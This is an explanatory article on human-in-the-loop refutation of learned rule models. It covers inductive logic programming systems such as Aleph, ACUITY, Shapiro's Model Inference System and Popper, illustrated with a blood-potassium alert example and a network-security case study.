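# Human-in-the-loop refutation of learned models

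## The loop of proposal, refutation and revision

In human-in-the-loop refutation, a domain expert can reject what a machine-learning system has concluded, and the system must then revise it. The expert may be a pathologist, a chemist or a network defender, and need not know how machine learning works. The system learns a model from examples, then shows the expert the model, or the reasons for particular predictions, in a form the expert can read and dispute. Researchers have built systems of this kind since the early 1980s, for tasks such as interpreting blood tests and explaining traffic on a computer network. Most of them learn if-then rules, because people can read rules, but some work with neural networks.

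### One round of the loop

Each round starts with the learner's current model, called the hypothesis. The expert inspects it and either accepts it or refutes it, which means rejecting it with or without a reason. After a refutation, the learner revises the hypothesis and the expert inspects the result. The loop stops when the expert is satisfied.

In *XAI Human-Machine collaboration applied to network security*, a study of traffic on an office network, a security specialist used such a loop to work out what one device was doing. The specialist assembles the data and some existing knowledge about networks, then picks one example to explain. The learner searches for a rule that explains the example and displays the rule. If the specialist accepts it, the learner sets aside every other example the rule explains and moves to one that is still unexplained. If not, the specialist enters the objection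 through a program called ACUITY and changes the constraints or settings, and the learner searches again. The paper does not strictly define an acceptable rule; the specialist only has to be content with it.

The reported session took seven interactions. The specialist chose a recurring sequence of four network events, rebutted the first explanation, wrote a constraint that turned out too broad, supplied a counterexample to another explanation, added two more constraints and accepted the next explanation. The accepted rule described a remote login to a named cloud server at ten minutes past the hour. The device's developers confirmed that its scheduler contained exactly this instruction. Their confirmation is stronger evidence for the rule than the specialist's acceptance, but it covers only one device and one pattern.

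### The potassium example

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants a learner to decide which blood-test reports need a telephone call to the doctor. High potassium is a good candidate because a severe excess can cause a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm and needs emergency treatment (Buño and Oliver, 2021, *POCT errors can lead to false potassium results*). But the reading can be falsely high if blood cells burst during or after sampling, which laboratories call haemolysis. Cells hold potassium at about 140–150 millimoles per litre and blood plasma at only 3.5–5.0, according to *Pseudonormokalemia case report*, so burst cells leak enough to raise the reading.

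Here are three invented reports, with the right decision for each:

| Report | Potassium (mmol/L) | Sample | Patient | Call the doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | undamaged | on a ward | yes |
| B | 4.2 | undamaged | on a ward | no |
| C | 5.9 | damaged | at a clinic | no; a fresh sample read normal |

The learner has seen only A and B, and it proposes "call if potassium is high". In the notation of logic programming this is

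`call(R) :- high_potassium(R).`

where R stands for any report and the sign `:-` means "if". The expert, a clinical biochemist, refutes the rule with report C: the sample is damaged, and the patient's potassium is in fact normal. The learner revises:

`call(R) :- high_potassium(R), undamaged(R).`

Salvagno, Demonte and Lippi (2019) describe a real case of this kind in *A paradigmatic case of haemolysis and pseudohyperkalemia in blood gas analysis*. A 51-year-old man's first blood sample had a potassium reading of 5.2, above that method's upper limit of 4.5. A second sample, drawn immediately afterwards into a different tube, read 4.6, which was normal for the method used on it. The laboratory then tested the first sample for burst red cells and found a haemolysis index ten times that of the second.

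Each of the two lines of logic above is a clause, an if-then rule with a conclusion on the left (its head) and one or more conditions on the right (its body). A hypothesis may contain many clauses, but here it has one. A rule's coverage is the set of cases it applies to. "Call if potassium is high" covers A and C, while the revised rule covers only A. Report C is a counterexample to the original rule, meaning a case that the hypothesis gets wrong.

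Neither clause defines "high" or "undamaged". Those definitions belong to the background knowledge, the facts and concepts that people give the learner in addition to its examples. "High" might mean above 5.0, and "undamaged" might mean a haemolysis index below some limit. In the network study, the specialist had added a definition of "beaconing", the regular contact that some devices make with a central server, and the accepted rule used it. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of machine learning that represents examples, background knowledge and hypotheses all as logic rules.

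One rule is more general than another, and the other more specific, if it covers every case the other covers. "Call if potassium is high" is therefore more general than the revised rule. Adding a condition to a clause can't make it cover new cases, and adding a clause to the hypothesis, such as "call if potassium is very low", can't make the hypothesis cover fewer. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) uses this ordering to classify mistakes. A hypothesis that covers a case it should exclude is too general, so the learner needs a more specific one. A hypothesis that misses a case it should cover is too specific, so the learner needs a more general one.

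A revision can exclude too many cases. Some patients with a damaged sample do have dangerously high potassium, and the revised rule no longer covers them. *Accuracy of Hemolyzed Potassium Levels in the Emergency Department* records that clinicians repeat the test in such cases. A learner would need to add another clause requesting a fresh sample. The biochemist would probably point out this gap in the next round.

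### What passes in each direction

*One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) describes the exchange between human and machine as questions, explanations and refutations. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) later turned this description into a protocol of tagged messages. An explanation gives an answer and a reason in the form "A because R", such as "call about C because its potassium is high". In a refutation, the expert objects to the reason and gives a counterexample. The biochemist can object that this reason is over-general, since it leads to a call about C, which needs none. She can also object that a reason is over-specific. If the learner gave "call about A because its potassium is high and the patient is on a ward", she could produce a clinic patient who needs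 a call just as much. Besides refutations, the expert can send new background knowledge, such as a definition of a damaged sample.

The biochemist's explanation gives the learner information that a label alone would not. Suppose she had marked report C "no call" and given no reason. The rule "call if potassium is high and the sample is undamaged" would fit all three reports, but so would "call if potassium is high and the patient is on a ward". Her reason, that the sample is damaged, allows the learner to choose the first rule.

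In active learning, a common method for reducing the number of labels needed, the system picks the cases and the human supplies the answers. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024) compares the human's role to that of an oracle, which in this literature means a source of answers that everyone treats as always correct. An expert who can see the hypothesis can look for its weak points instead of waiting for a question. Many systems combine the two arrangements. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026), a review of software that outlines objects in images, describes setups where the system proposes a view and the human chooses what to mark in it.

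Overriding a decision leaves the rule behind it unchanged. A technician who cancels the call about report C saves one telephone call, but the next damaged sample triggers the same mistake. That sample may arrive soon, since one emergency-department study found some haemolysis in 32% of samples. Sporring makes the same distinction for images, where a correction may repair the image on the screen, train the model for later images, or do both.

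Unlike an override, a revision can improve or damage answers to cases that nobody has reviewed yet. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) tested this by giving a system corrections and having it write reusable rules from them. When the corrections came from only half of the clinical trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. The corrections were simulated from reference answers, so the result does not show that live experts would supply equally good ones. On 17 questions about one class of drugs, however, the system reused a rule it had learned for a neighbouring class, and its F1 score, which reflects both missed and false answers, fell from 100% to 5.9%.

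### What the expert can reject

An expert can object to a single prediction, to the reason for it, to a whole rule, or to the vocabulary the learner uses for its rules. Some systems accept several of these objections. *SWIRL* (2025), a tool that groups warnings from program-checking software, lets a user judge one warning, dismiss everything a rule has matched, or highlight the code that matters.

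An expert who says "Do not telephone about report C" rejects a prediction. Rejecting the reason for a prediction is a separate step, because a prediction can be right for the wrong reason. For example, a rule to telephone the doctor only about ward patients correctly gives "no call" for report C, but only because the patient was at a clinic. An expert who checks only predictions would accept this rule. If report D then arrives from the clinic, with potassium at 6.5 and a sound sample, the rule fails to alert the doctor.

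Srinvasan and colleagues describe a real case in which a radiologist assessed a system's Covid-19 predictions from chest X-rays and its written explanations for them. The radiologist judged 21 of 30 predictions correct. Of the explanations for those 21, the radiologist found 17 sufficient, one incomplete and three incorrect. Counting only correct predictions would have missed the four flawed explanations. A second radiologist refuted a different set of explanations, so the results depend partly on who does the assessment.

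A rule learner normally shows the clause that produced the prediction. Other learners may show an explanation that a separate procedure generated afterwards, and rejecting that explanation may not change what caused the prediction.

Rejecting a whole rule goes further because it also covers cases the expert has never seen. In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model writes text-matching rules that people can read and criticise. One rule, meant to find quantities in court judgments, also matched case numbers such as 1432/03, which look like fractions. It had matched only two passages in the development data, both correctly, but its F1 on the test data was 5.7 out of 100. A person who reads such a rule can object to it as a whole, and the language model uses the objection to revise it.

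Objections to vocabulary are the hardest to act on. Buño and Oliver note that the blood-gas analysers common in emergency departments cannot detect haemolysis. If the laboratory's data came from such a machine, no column would record whether a sample was damaged. A damaged sample and a sound one could then look identical, and no rule in the available terms would separate them, however often the biochemist refuted the model. Srinvasan and colleagues found this limit in PEIRS, an early and successful aid for pathologists in which users fixed most of the vocabulary at the start. Overcoming the limit requires a new concept and the data to go with it.

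### Popper's refutations and Michie's criteria

Several builders of these systems cite the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that no number of favourable observations can prove a general law but a single contrary one can show it false. On this view, science advances by conjecture and refutation. People propose bold theories, try to refute them, and provisionally keep those that survive. Shapiro (1981) based the Model Inference System on this method in *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts*, and Cropper and Morel named their learner Popper.

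The same logic applies here. If the hypothesis and the background knowledge together imply that report C needs a call, and it doesn't, then at least one part of the hypothesis or the background knowledge is false, but logic alone does not show which part. The rule may lack a condition, or someone may have set the threshold for "high" too low. Accepting a rule means only that nobody has refuted it yet.

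Popper's theories are tested against experience, whereas a person, who can be mistaken, judges the learner's hypothesis. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore distinguish the expert from the oracle, which the expert may consult, though doing so takes time and money. In the laboratory, a fresh blood sample comes close to being such an oracle. Many other methods treat the expert as the oracle.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, valued refutation for safety reasons. He described a 1977 chess program that played one endgame by looking up moves in a giant precomputed table. International masters could not beat it and were baffled by its moves, and the only explanation available for a move was that it was in the table. Michie thought this was tolerable in chess but dangerous in air traffic control or nuclear power, where he wanted decisions to be "not only scrutable but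 refutable".

In 1988 he set out three criteria for machine learning. A weak learner uses sample data to improve its performance on later data. A strong learner must also express what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner must express it in symbols that are "operationally effective", which researchers usually take to mean that a person taught by the machine performs better than one who studied the data alone. A potassium learner is weak if it only flags reports, strong if it also prints its rule, and ultra-strong if a trainee who reads the rule then judges reports better than one who studied the old reports unaided.

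Printing a learned rule does not guarantee that it meets the ultra-strong criterion. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found that some learned rules improved people's play in simple two-player games, while others were too complex to absorb or apply and left people playing worse than those who had learned alone. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people the strategy being tested.

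Baskar and colleagues observe that all three criteria concern what the machine can convey to the human and omit what the human can convey to the machine. A learner could teach its potassium rule to every trainee in the laboratory and still have no way to receive the biochemist's objection about the damaged sample.

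## What an expert can tell a rule learner, and what each objection excludes

The biochemist who rejects a rule about potassium has to put her objection in a form the learner can use. Aleph, an ILP system that Ashwin Srinivasan developed at Oxford, accepts a small, fixed set of short replies. In its incremental mode, it displays one rule at a time and waits for her to type a reply. Some replies remove a definite set of rules from the search and others add an example to the data, so choosing the wrong reply can remove the rule she wants.

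According to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), Aleph is one of the most popular ILP systems because it is stable, easy to obtain and effective. Most people run it in batch mode, where they load all the examples and background knowledge and then read the finished rules. Incremental mode is less common and takes more work, because the user has to supply examples and judge every result.

### One cycle in Aleph

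SWI-Prolog's *aleph*, the manual for a version of Aleph for a free implementation of the logic language Prolog, divides the incremental cycle into four steps. First, the user names an example to explain or accepts one that Aleph offers. Aleph then builds the most specific rule that explains the example, searches the more general rules for the best one, and shows it to the user to judge. The cycle repeats until the user has no more examples.

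Suppose the biochemist starts with report A, from the ward patient with a potassium of 6.8 and an undamaged sample, who needs a call. Aleph gathers the conditions in its background knowledge that are true of A and puts them all into one rule:

`call(R) :- high_potassium(R), undamaged(R), on_ward(R).`

ILP researchers call this the bottom clause. It is too narrow to be much use as it stands, but it bounds the search, because Aleph considers only rules that keep some of these conditions and drop the rest. (The manual notes that this simple picture leaves out some of the more general rules. In this small example it leaves out none.)

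The bottom clause also limits which conditions the biochemist can see. It contains no condition about clinics, because A's patient was on a ward. A condition can appear only if someone has declared that rules may use it, so if nobody has declared `undamaged`, no verdict on a rule will make it appear. She would have to type the declaration herself, which she can do when Aleph prompts her for a verdict.

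Three conditions give 2³ = 8 possible rules. Here they are with the most general at the top:

```
                      (no condition)

      high              undamaged              ward

 high + undamaged      high + ward       undamaged + ward

                high + undamaged + ward
```

The top rule would require the laboratory to phone about every report, and each step down adds a condition. Mathematicians call this arrangement a lattice.

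Report B, which has a normal potassium of 4.2, is a negative example, meaning a case the rule should not cover. B has an undamaged sample and a ward patient, so all four rules that leave out potassium wrongly cover it. The `noise` setting limits how many negative examples an acceptable rule may cover, and setting it to zero excludes those four rules. Aleph's default search favours short rules, so it displays "call if potassium is high" from the four that remain.

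### What each reply removes

The biochemist can now give one of these replies:

| Reply | Effect |
|---|---|
| `ok` | adds the rule to the hypothesis |
| `prune` | bars the rule and every more specific rule |
| `overgeneral` | bars the rule and every more general rule |
| `overgeneral because not E` | adds case E as a negative example |
| `overspecific because E` | adds case E as a positive example, one that the hypothesis should cover |

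She can also type ordinary Aleph commands before she decides. One of them, `covers`, lists the positive examples that the displayed rule covers.

The right rule in this example is "high + undamaged". The next table shows what happens to each of the eight rules when she objects to "high". Report C has a reading of 5.9, a damaged sample and a clinic patient who needs no call.

| Rule | Fits A and B? | After `prune` | After `overgeneral` | After `overgeneral because not C` |
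|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no condition) | no | stays | barred | barred |
| high | yes | barred | barred | barred |
| undamaged | no | stays | stays | stays |
| ward | no | stays | stays | stays |
| **high + undamaged** | yes | **barred** | stays | stays |
| high + ward | yes | barred | stays | stays |
| undamaged + ward | no | stays | stays | stays |
| high + undamaged + ward | yes | barred | stays | stays |

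`prune` is the wrong reply here because it bars every rule that mentions potassium. Report B has already eliminated the others, so Aleph has no rule left that explains A. `prune` means that no refinement of the rule is worth looking at, but it is easy to mistake for a request to delete only the rule on the screen. It would be a sensible reply to "call if the patient is on a ward" if she were sure that the ward should play no part in the decision.

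`overgeneral` can also bar every rule in the lattice. Suppose Aleph had displayed the longest rule, "high + undamaged + ward". The biochemist dislikes the ward condition and types `overgeneral`, meaning only that the rule is wrong. Every other rule in the lattice is more general, so her reply bars all eight. She should have typed `overspecific` and named a clinic patient who needs a call.

The `prune` reply removes the right rule whenever the displayed rule is more general than the right one, and `overgeneral` removes it whenever the displayed rule is more specific. If the displayed rule is neither, both replies are safe. For example, "high + ward" is neither more general nor more specific than "high + undamaged", so the biochemist could exclude it with either reply and keep the rule she wants.

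The two replies also differ greatly in how many rules they remove. If the bottom clause has *n* conditions and the displayed rule has *k* of them, `prune` bars 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ rules and `overgeneral` bars 2ᵏ. For "high" in the small lattice, `prune` bars four rules and `overgeneral` bars two. With 20 conditions in the bottom clause, using `prune` on a one-condition rule would bar 524,288 rules, half of the total, while `overgeneral` would still bar two. Since Aleph tends to show short rules early, an expert who types only `overgeneral` makes slow progress at first, but takes a large risk by typing `prune`.

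### Giving a case and giving a verdict

In the table, `overgeneral` and `overgeneral because not C` remove the same two rules, but they have different effects in later searches. Suppose the biochemist next asks Aleph to explain report D, from a clinic patient with a potassium of 6.5 and a sound sample, who needs a call. D's bottom clause contains "clinic" instead of "ward", so the search now includes the rule "high + clinic". Her verdict that "high" is overgeneral doesn't exclude this rule, which is more specific. Report C does exclude it, because C came from a clinic and had a high reading, so the rule wrongly covers it. Aleph checks every new rule against the counterexample, including rules that nobody had thought of when she supplied it.

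A rule barred by a verdict, however, stays barred whatever the data, whereas a rule that covers C can still be acceptable if someone raises `noise` to 1 because the laboratory's records contain errors. The biochemist can also give a verdict without a case, perhaps because she knows about burst cells from her training but has no report of them.

Aleph has a further option between the two. The manual points out that a general constraint can be a more compact way to supply negative information than a list of cases. The biochemist could write

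`false :- call(R), damaged(R).`

which forbids any hypothesis that calls for a telephone call about a damaged sample. This one line does the work of every negative example with a damaged sample, including those the laboratory has not received yet. If she is wrong about damaged samples, of course, it is wrong about all of them too.

Unlike the other objections, `overspecific because E` bars nothing. Suppose the biochemist has rejected "high" and Aleph now displays "high + ward". This rule and "high + undamaged" both cover A and avoid B and C, so the data give no reason to prefer either. She replies `overspecific because D`. "High + ward" misses D, but it remains a legal rule because a hypothesis can have several clauses and another clause might cover D. However, the two rules no longer score the same. By default, Aleph scores a rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number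 of negative ones, so "high + undamaged" now scores two, for A and D, while "high + ward" scores one.

The reply `ok` may have the most lasting consequences. If the biochemist had accepted "high" before she thought of report C, no clause Aleph added afterwards could have prevented the false call, because adding clauses never makes a hypothesis cover less.

### A worked session: membership of a list

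SWI-Prolog distributes a short script in which a user teaches Aleph the concept of list membership. The script contains the settings and the replies the user should type. It omits the rules Aleph displays at each point, but a reader can infer most of them from the settings with little doubt.

Aleph may use two building blocks: splitting a list into its first element and the remainder, and membership itself, which makes a recursive rule possible. `noise` is zero, and the script starts with no negative examples.

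The user first offers the example `mem(1,[1])`, meaning that 1 is a member of the list containing only 1. With nothing to rule it out, the shortest rule wins:

`mem(A,B).`

According to this rule, anything is a member of any list. The user types `overgeneral`, then `show(constraints)` to look at what Aleph has stored, then `none` to finish replying. Aleph offers the same example again, since nothing explains it yet, and the user types `ok` to take it. (At this prompt `ok` means "use the example you suggest". Only after a rule appears does it mean "accept the rule".) The barred rule can't return, and the next candidate is

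`mem(A,B) :- B = [A|C].`

Here `[A|C]` is a list whose first element is A and whose remaining elements are C, so the rule makes A a member of any list that starts with A. The user accepts the rule.

The next example is `mem(1,[2,1])`, where 1 is in second place. The shortest candidate now requires only that the list have at least one element, which would make 1 a member of `[2,3]`. This time the user gives a reason: the rule is overgeneral because 1 is not a member of `[2,3]`. Aleph adds that case as a negative example and searches again. The user accepts the next rule and stops. The rule needed to complete the definition is

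`mem(A,B) :- B = [C|D], mem(A,D).`

A is a member of a list if A is a member of whatever follows the first element. Together with the rule the user accepted earlier, this rule is correct for lists of any length.

When the user rejected "anything is a member of any list" in this session, a verdict was enough, because only one sensible candidate remained. After the counterexample, two candidates remain, the recursive rule and "A is in second place". The second-place rule also explains why 1 is in `[2,1]` and excludes `[2,3]`. Nothing in the data favours the recursive rule, so the user has to recognise it. If the second-place rule appeared instead, the right reply would be `overspecific`, with a case such as 1 in `[2,3,1]`.

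The order of the examples matters too. The recursive condition can enter the bottom clause for `[2,1]` only because Aleph already has the fact that 1 is a member of `[1]`, so a user who began with `[2,1]` would not get it. *Inductive logic programming at 30* notes that Aleph has difficulty learning recursive programs because it learns one clause at a time. Here the user makes up for that by choosing a helpful order, which is possible for someone who already knows the answer. An expert who is using the learner to find something out may not know which example should come first.

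### ACUITY

Typed verdicts become tedious when the bottom clause has dozens of conditions and the data fill a large database. Ray and Moyle (2021) proposed ACUITY for such cases in *Towards expert-guided elucidation of cyber attacks through interactive inductive logic programming*. ACUITY is a wrapper around Aleph that adds two ways to rebut or shape a proposed rule and two ways to query or import data from several sources. An expert can look up what a rule covers, object to it, or say what sort of rule she wants next. Ray and Moyle tried it on a past attack by the ransomware CryptoWall, using data from a test network with one infected laptop.

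The fullest account of ACUITY in use is *XAI Human-Machine collaboration applied to network security*, the office-network study by Moyle et al. (2024). They recorded which devices connected to which addresses at a small business over 172 days in 2021. The busiest day had more than 560,000 connections. Nobody had labelled the connections as harmless or malicious, so ordinary supervised learning was impossible.

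To find a manageable target, Moyle et al. estimated how likely each device on the network was to make a connection unlike any it had made before, and chose one of the most predictable. One day of its traffic contained 3,613 connection events. (The article gives the date as both 10 January and 1 January.) A compression program called SEQUITUR searched these events for repeated sequences and found 129 patterns, which the specialist could browse as coloured tiles. The specialist chose a pattern of four events that occurred 18 times that day.

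The specialist defined beaconing with a fragment of Prolog that checked whether a pattern recurred at about the same minute of the hour. Aleph could not have found the accepted rule without this definition. Malware also beacons, so this regular timing does not show whether a device's contact is harmless.

For this pattern, the bottom clause had 57 literals, the conclusion plus 56 conditions. Choosing freely among the 56 conditions gives about 7 × 10¹⁶ rules. Moyle et al. put the search space higher, at 2.40 × 10³², but don't show the calculation. With either figure, an expert who could only type `overgeneral` at short rules would need a very long time to search the space.

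Two of the three constraints that the expert added during the session reflected what the expert found most interesting. The article's description of the other, that the expert "defines an over-general constraint", could mean that the constraint was itself too broad, or that the expert used it to reject an over-general rule, as Aleph's `overgeneral` does. The complete session is in a technical report, *Identifying IOT-like devices and using Collaborative XAI to understand their cyber security* (2023).

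The accepted rule, with its names simplified, was:

```
explained(P) :-
    starts_with(P,B), next(B,C), next(C,D),
    service(D,ssh), destination(D,cloud_server),
    beaconing(P,10).
```

P is the pattern, and B, C and D are its first three events. The conditions on D describe the remote login (`ssh`), and the rule places no condition on the fourth event. The server's name, the service and the number 10 are specific values. Aleph can take such values from the bottom clause of the example it is explaining instead of guessing them.

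Aleph had one positive example and two negative ones when it produced this rule. One negative example came directly from the specialist. ACUITY derived the other from the specialist's rebuttal and gave it an artificial name, `sk_1_1_rule_id`. The prefix suggests a Skolem constant, logicians' term for an invented individual. If so, ACUITY probably turns a rebuttal into an imaginary case that fits the rejected rule and marks it as negative. Any rule at least as general as the rejected one would also cover that case, so the rebuttal would have the same effect as `overgeneral`.

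With only three examples, a great many rules would have scored as well as the accepted one. The concept of beaconing and the specialist's constraints mostly determined the choice among them, so there is good reason to ask for evidence from outside the session.

### How well the network rule held up

Moyle et al. checked the rule against the whole day of traffic, where it covered the chosen pattern and one other, which was an extension of the first. They then applied the rule to another day of the device's logs, picked at random, and found the behaviour 24 times, at the hourly times the rule predicted. This is the best evidence in the study, because the specialist had not shaped the rule to fit that day.

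The remaining check compared the rule with the device's own program. The developers confirmed the rule, and the article prints the scheduler line on which they based their confirmation. The printed schedule is `*/10 * * * *`, which in standard notation means every ten minutes. The rule's timing, once an hour at ten past, would begin with `10`, without the `*/`. The program therefore matches the rule on the server and the remote login, but not on the timing. If the printed line is accurate, the device tries to connect 144 times a day and the rule accounts for 24 of them. A security system that allowed only the behaviour in the rule would raise an alarm about the other 120. In the terms of Aleph's replies, the specialist may have typed `ok` to a rule that was overspecific.

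The device was also an unusually easy subject. It was the traffic monitor that the researchers had installed for the study, and the only fully identified device on the network. That made the check against its program possible, but the result is little evidence of how the method would perform on an unfamiliar device with erratic traffic. Moyle et al. call the experiment a proof of principle.

The study had no comparison group, since nobody ran Aleph on the same pattern without the specialist or timed a second specialist working from the raw logs. Moyle et al. report that the specialist was relieved not to have to study detailed logs, which is plausible, but they give no measurement of the time saved. They also conclude that the system meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion. Their evidence that the rule is "operationally effective" is that a computer can run it on later logs. The study had no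 participants, so it could not apply the more demanding test of whether people do better after learning the rule.

Whether other specialists could run such a session is an open question. Moyle helped design ACUITY, and the inputs, constraints and settings are all fragments of Prolog. *Inductive logic programming at 30* warns that Aleph's many settings can greatly affect what it learns. *Interactive Model Refinement in Relational Domains with Inductive Logic Programming* (Deane and Ray, 2023) presents a visual interface meant to let experts with no background in logic explore and edit learned rules. Earlier interfaces of this kind needed data in a single table, but this one works on linked records, such as devices and their connections. An interface like this could reduce mistakes caused by syntax, but a biochemist would still have to know whether a rule is too general or too specific.

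Aleph and ACUITY must treat the expert's replies as true, even a `prune` that leaves no rule able to explain report A. Moyle et al. acknowledge that their system does not meet Srinivasan and colleagues' two-way standard, because the machine cannot refute a hypothesis proposed by its human collaborator. A learner that could do so might report that the `prune` had excluded every rule consistent with A and B. Baskar and colleagues' protocol lets either side refute the other. Researchers can rewrite the log of an ACUITY session using the protocol's tagged messages to see how much two-way refutation took place.

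## How counterexamples locate faults and narrow the search

When a hypothesis consists of a single rule, a counterexample leaves little doubt that the rule is at fault. Larger hypotheses contain rules that depend on one another, and a wrong answer may come from any of them. The Model Inference System, which Shapiro published in 1981, finds the faulty rule by asking a person a few questions about the case. More recent learners also use the failure to discard other hypotheses that would make the same mistake, often without testing them.

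### Tracing a wrong answer to one rule

Suppose the laboratory's learner now has three rules, which separate the reading on the report from the actual level in the patient's blood:

```
call(R) :- in_danger(R).                % rule 1
in_danger(R) :- patient_high(R).        % rule 2
patient_high(R) :- reading_high(R).     % rule 3
```

For report C, the learner derives three conclusions in order: the patient's potassium is high (rule 3), the patient is in danger (rule 2), and the laboratory should call (rule 1). The biochemist knows the last conclusion is false because a fresh sample showed normal potassium.

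The Model Inference System works back through this proof from the end and asks her about each step:

| Question about report C | Her answer | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient in danger? | no | the error arose before rule 1 |
| Is the patient's potassium high? | no | the error arose before rule 2 |
| Is the reading high? | yes | rule 3 is false |

Rule 3 has a true condition and a false conclusion, so the system withdraws it. If she had answered "yes" to the first question, the system would have withdrawn rule 1 and asked no more questions.

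This procedure, called contradiction backtracing, always finds a false rule if the recorded facts are true. The proof begins with those facts and ends with a false conclusion, so at least one step must lead from true conditions to a false conclusion. The rule used at that step is false, and no change to the other rules could make it true. When a rule has several conditions, the system looks for a false one and follows the proof of that condition. The answers don't show that the remaining rules are correct. Rule 2 only passed on an error from rule 3, but it may still be wrong about some other patient.

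Sammut, in *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming*, sets out the full cycle. The system starts with no rules and reads one example at a time. While the hypothesis implies something false, the system traces the fault and removes a rule. While the hypothesis fails to imply something true, the system adds a refined version of a rule it has already withdrawn. It reads the next example only when the hypothesis agrees with all the known facts. In the laboratory, removing rule 3 leaves no way to derive the call about report A, so the system tries refinements of rule 3 until it reaches

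`patient_high(R) :- reading_high(R), undamaged(R).`

Shapiro proved that the system identifies a correct hypothesis "in the limit", meaning that it eventually settles on one and keeps it. Nobody can tell when that has happened, because the next example might force another change. Sammut adds that the work left open how to search efficiently, which is a serious gap when the number of possible refinements is huge.

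Algorithmic debugging uses the same idea to find faults in software. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) defines a faulty step as one that produces a wrong result from correct parts. In its example, a sorting program returns the list `[2,1]` unchanged. The program takes the first number, 2, and splits the rest of the list into smaller and larger numbers, but it puts 1 among the larger ones. Answering the debugger's questions, the programmer says that this split is wrong and that splitting an empty list should give two empty lists. Those two answers locate the fault in a rule that puts a number among the larger ones without checking its size, so the programmer doesn't have to look at the other rules.

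Finding a fault in a chain of 1,000 proof steps could take nearly 1,000 answers if the questions start at one end. In the divide-and-query strategy, which also goes back to Shapiro, each question is about a step near the middle of those remaining. Either answer rules out about half of them, so about ten answers are enough.

Even a few questions can be hard to answer. The biochemist cannot tell from report C alone whether the patient's potassium is really high, so she may need another blood sample to answer the second question. Some debuggers accept "don't know" and look for an easier question. Questions about missing answers are even harder. If the learner fails to call about a patient in danger, there is no proof to trace, and the debugger has to ask whether a whole set of answers is complete. It can then narrow the fault only to a group of rules with the same kind of conclusion. Caballero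 and colleagues acknowledge that, 35 years after its invention, algorithmic debugging had not moved from universities into industry.

### What one failure rules out

The Model Inference System repairs one hypothesis, a rule at a time. Cropper and Morel's learner, Popper, discards whole families of hypotheses. It asks nobody any questions and relies on labelled examples instead. Morel (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming as Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, describes its loop in three stages:

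- **Generate:** a logic solver picks a hypothesis that satisfies every constraint so far.
- **Test:** Popper runs the hypothesis on the examples and stops if it gets them all right.
- **Constrain:** Popper turns any failure into new constraints, and the loop starts again.

A hypothesis that misses a case it should cover leads to a specialisation constraint, which bans that hypothesis and every more specific one, because more specific hypotheses cover at most the same cases and so must miss this one too. A hypothesis that covers a case it should exclude leads to a generalisation constraint, which bans that hypothesis and every more general one, because more general hypotheses cover at least the same cases and so must wrongly cover this one too. Both constraints are sound: they never remove a hypothesis that gets every example right. If someone has labelled an example wrongly, the hypothesis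 that fits the examples may not be the one the laboratory needs.

In this example, reports A and D need a call, and B and C do not. Rules can use the conditions "high", "undamaged" and "ward". Popper requires at least one condition here, so there are seven possible rules, and it tries short rules first.

| Rule tested | Wrongly covers | Wrongly misses | Rules banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | C | none | high |
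| undamaged | B | none | undamaged |
| ward | B | D | ward, high + ward, undamaged + ward, high + undamaged + ward |
| high + undamaged | none | none | none; Popper accepts it |

Three failures eliminate six rules, leaving only the correct one. The failure of "Ward" eliminates the most because that rule misses report D, which is from a clinic patient, and any rule made by adding conditions to "Ward" will miss D too.

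The two constraints ban the same rules as Aleph's replies `overgeneral` and `prune`, but Popper applies them only when an example justifies it. It would not have pruned the refinements of "call if potassium is high", because that rule misses no patient who needs a call.

The constraints apply to whole hypotheses, so Popper can still consider "high + ward" in combination with another rule for clinic patients.

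### Blaming part of a rule

Popper treats a failed hypothesis as a unit, so it doesn't use information about which condition caused the failure. Suppose Popper had tested "ward + high" before "ward". The rule misses D, so Popper bans it and the longer rule with all three conditions. But D's potassium is high, and the rule missed D only because the patient was at a clinic. That failure therefore justifies banning every single-rule hypothesis that contains "ward".

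Morel describes an extension of Popper, called Hempel, that draws this further conclusion. Hempel records which conditions the computer checked before a rule failed. The computer checks them from left to right, so on report D it stops at "ward" and never reaches "high". Hempel cuts the rule down to the part the computer reached, "call if the patient is on a ward", and tests this shorter rule on D. If the shorter rule also fails, Hempel bans it and every more specific rule. It needs this second test because the shorter rule is more general than the original and might succeed where the original failed.

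When the hypothesis wrongly covers a case, Hempel identifies the rules used in the proof. For report C, it would identify all three laboratory rules. It can't single out rule 3, as the Model Inference System did, because no one can tell it whether the patient was in danger.

Hempel considered fewer hypotheses than Popper on all 13 list puzzles, and fewer than half as many on seven. In one run of a puzzle called `dropk`, Popper tried 851 programs that contained the same unworkable fragment, and Hempel tried 48. To learn the scoring rules of rock, paper, scissors, Popper needed more than 10,000 hypotheses and Hempel about 250.

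Hempel gains most when it can trace a failure to a short fragment, because short fragments appear in many hypotheses. On a puzzle called `evens`, it tested 354 programs before it found a fragment that Popper would not have tried anyway. The extra checking also takes time, and Hempel was slower than Popper on one of the 13 puzzles. Aleph did better than Hempel on all four toy-train classification problems, apparently because Aleph builds its rules from the features of an actual example.

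### How many counterexamples a learner needs

An expert's time is limited, so it matters how many counterexamples a learner may need. Angluin (1988) analysed this in *Queries and Concept Learning* using equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes a hypothesis and a person or program either confirms that it is exactly right or returns a counterexample. (The Model Inference System uses simpler queries about whether one particular statement is true.) Angluin's bounds hold even if the learner always receives the least helpful counterexample.

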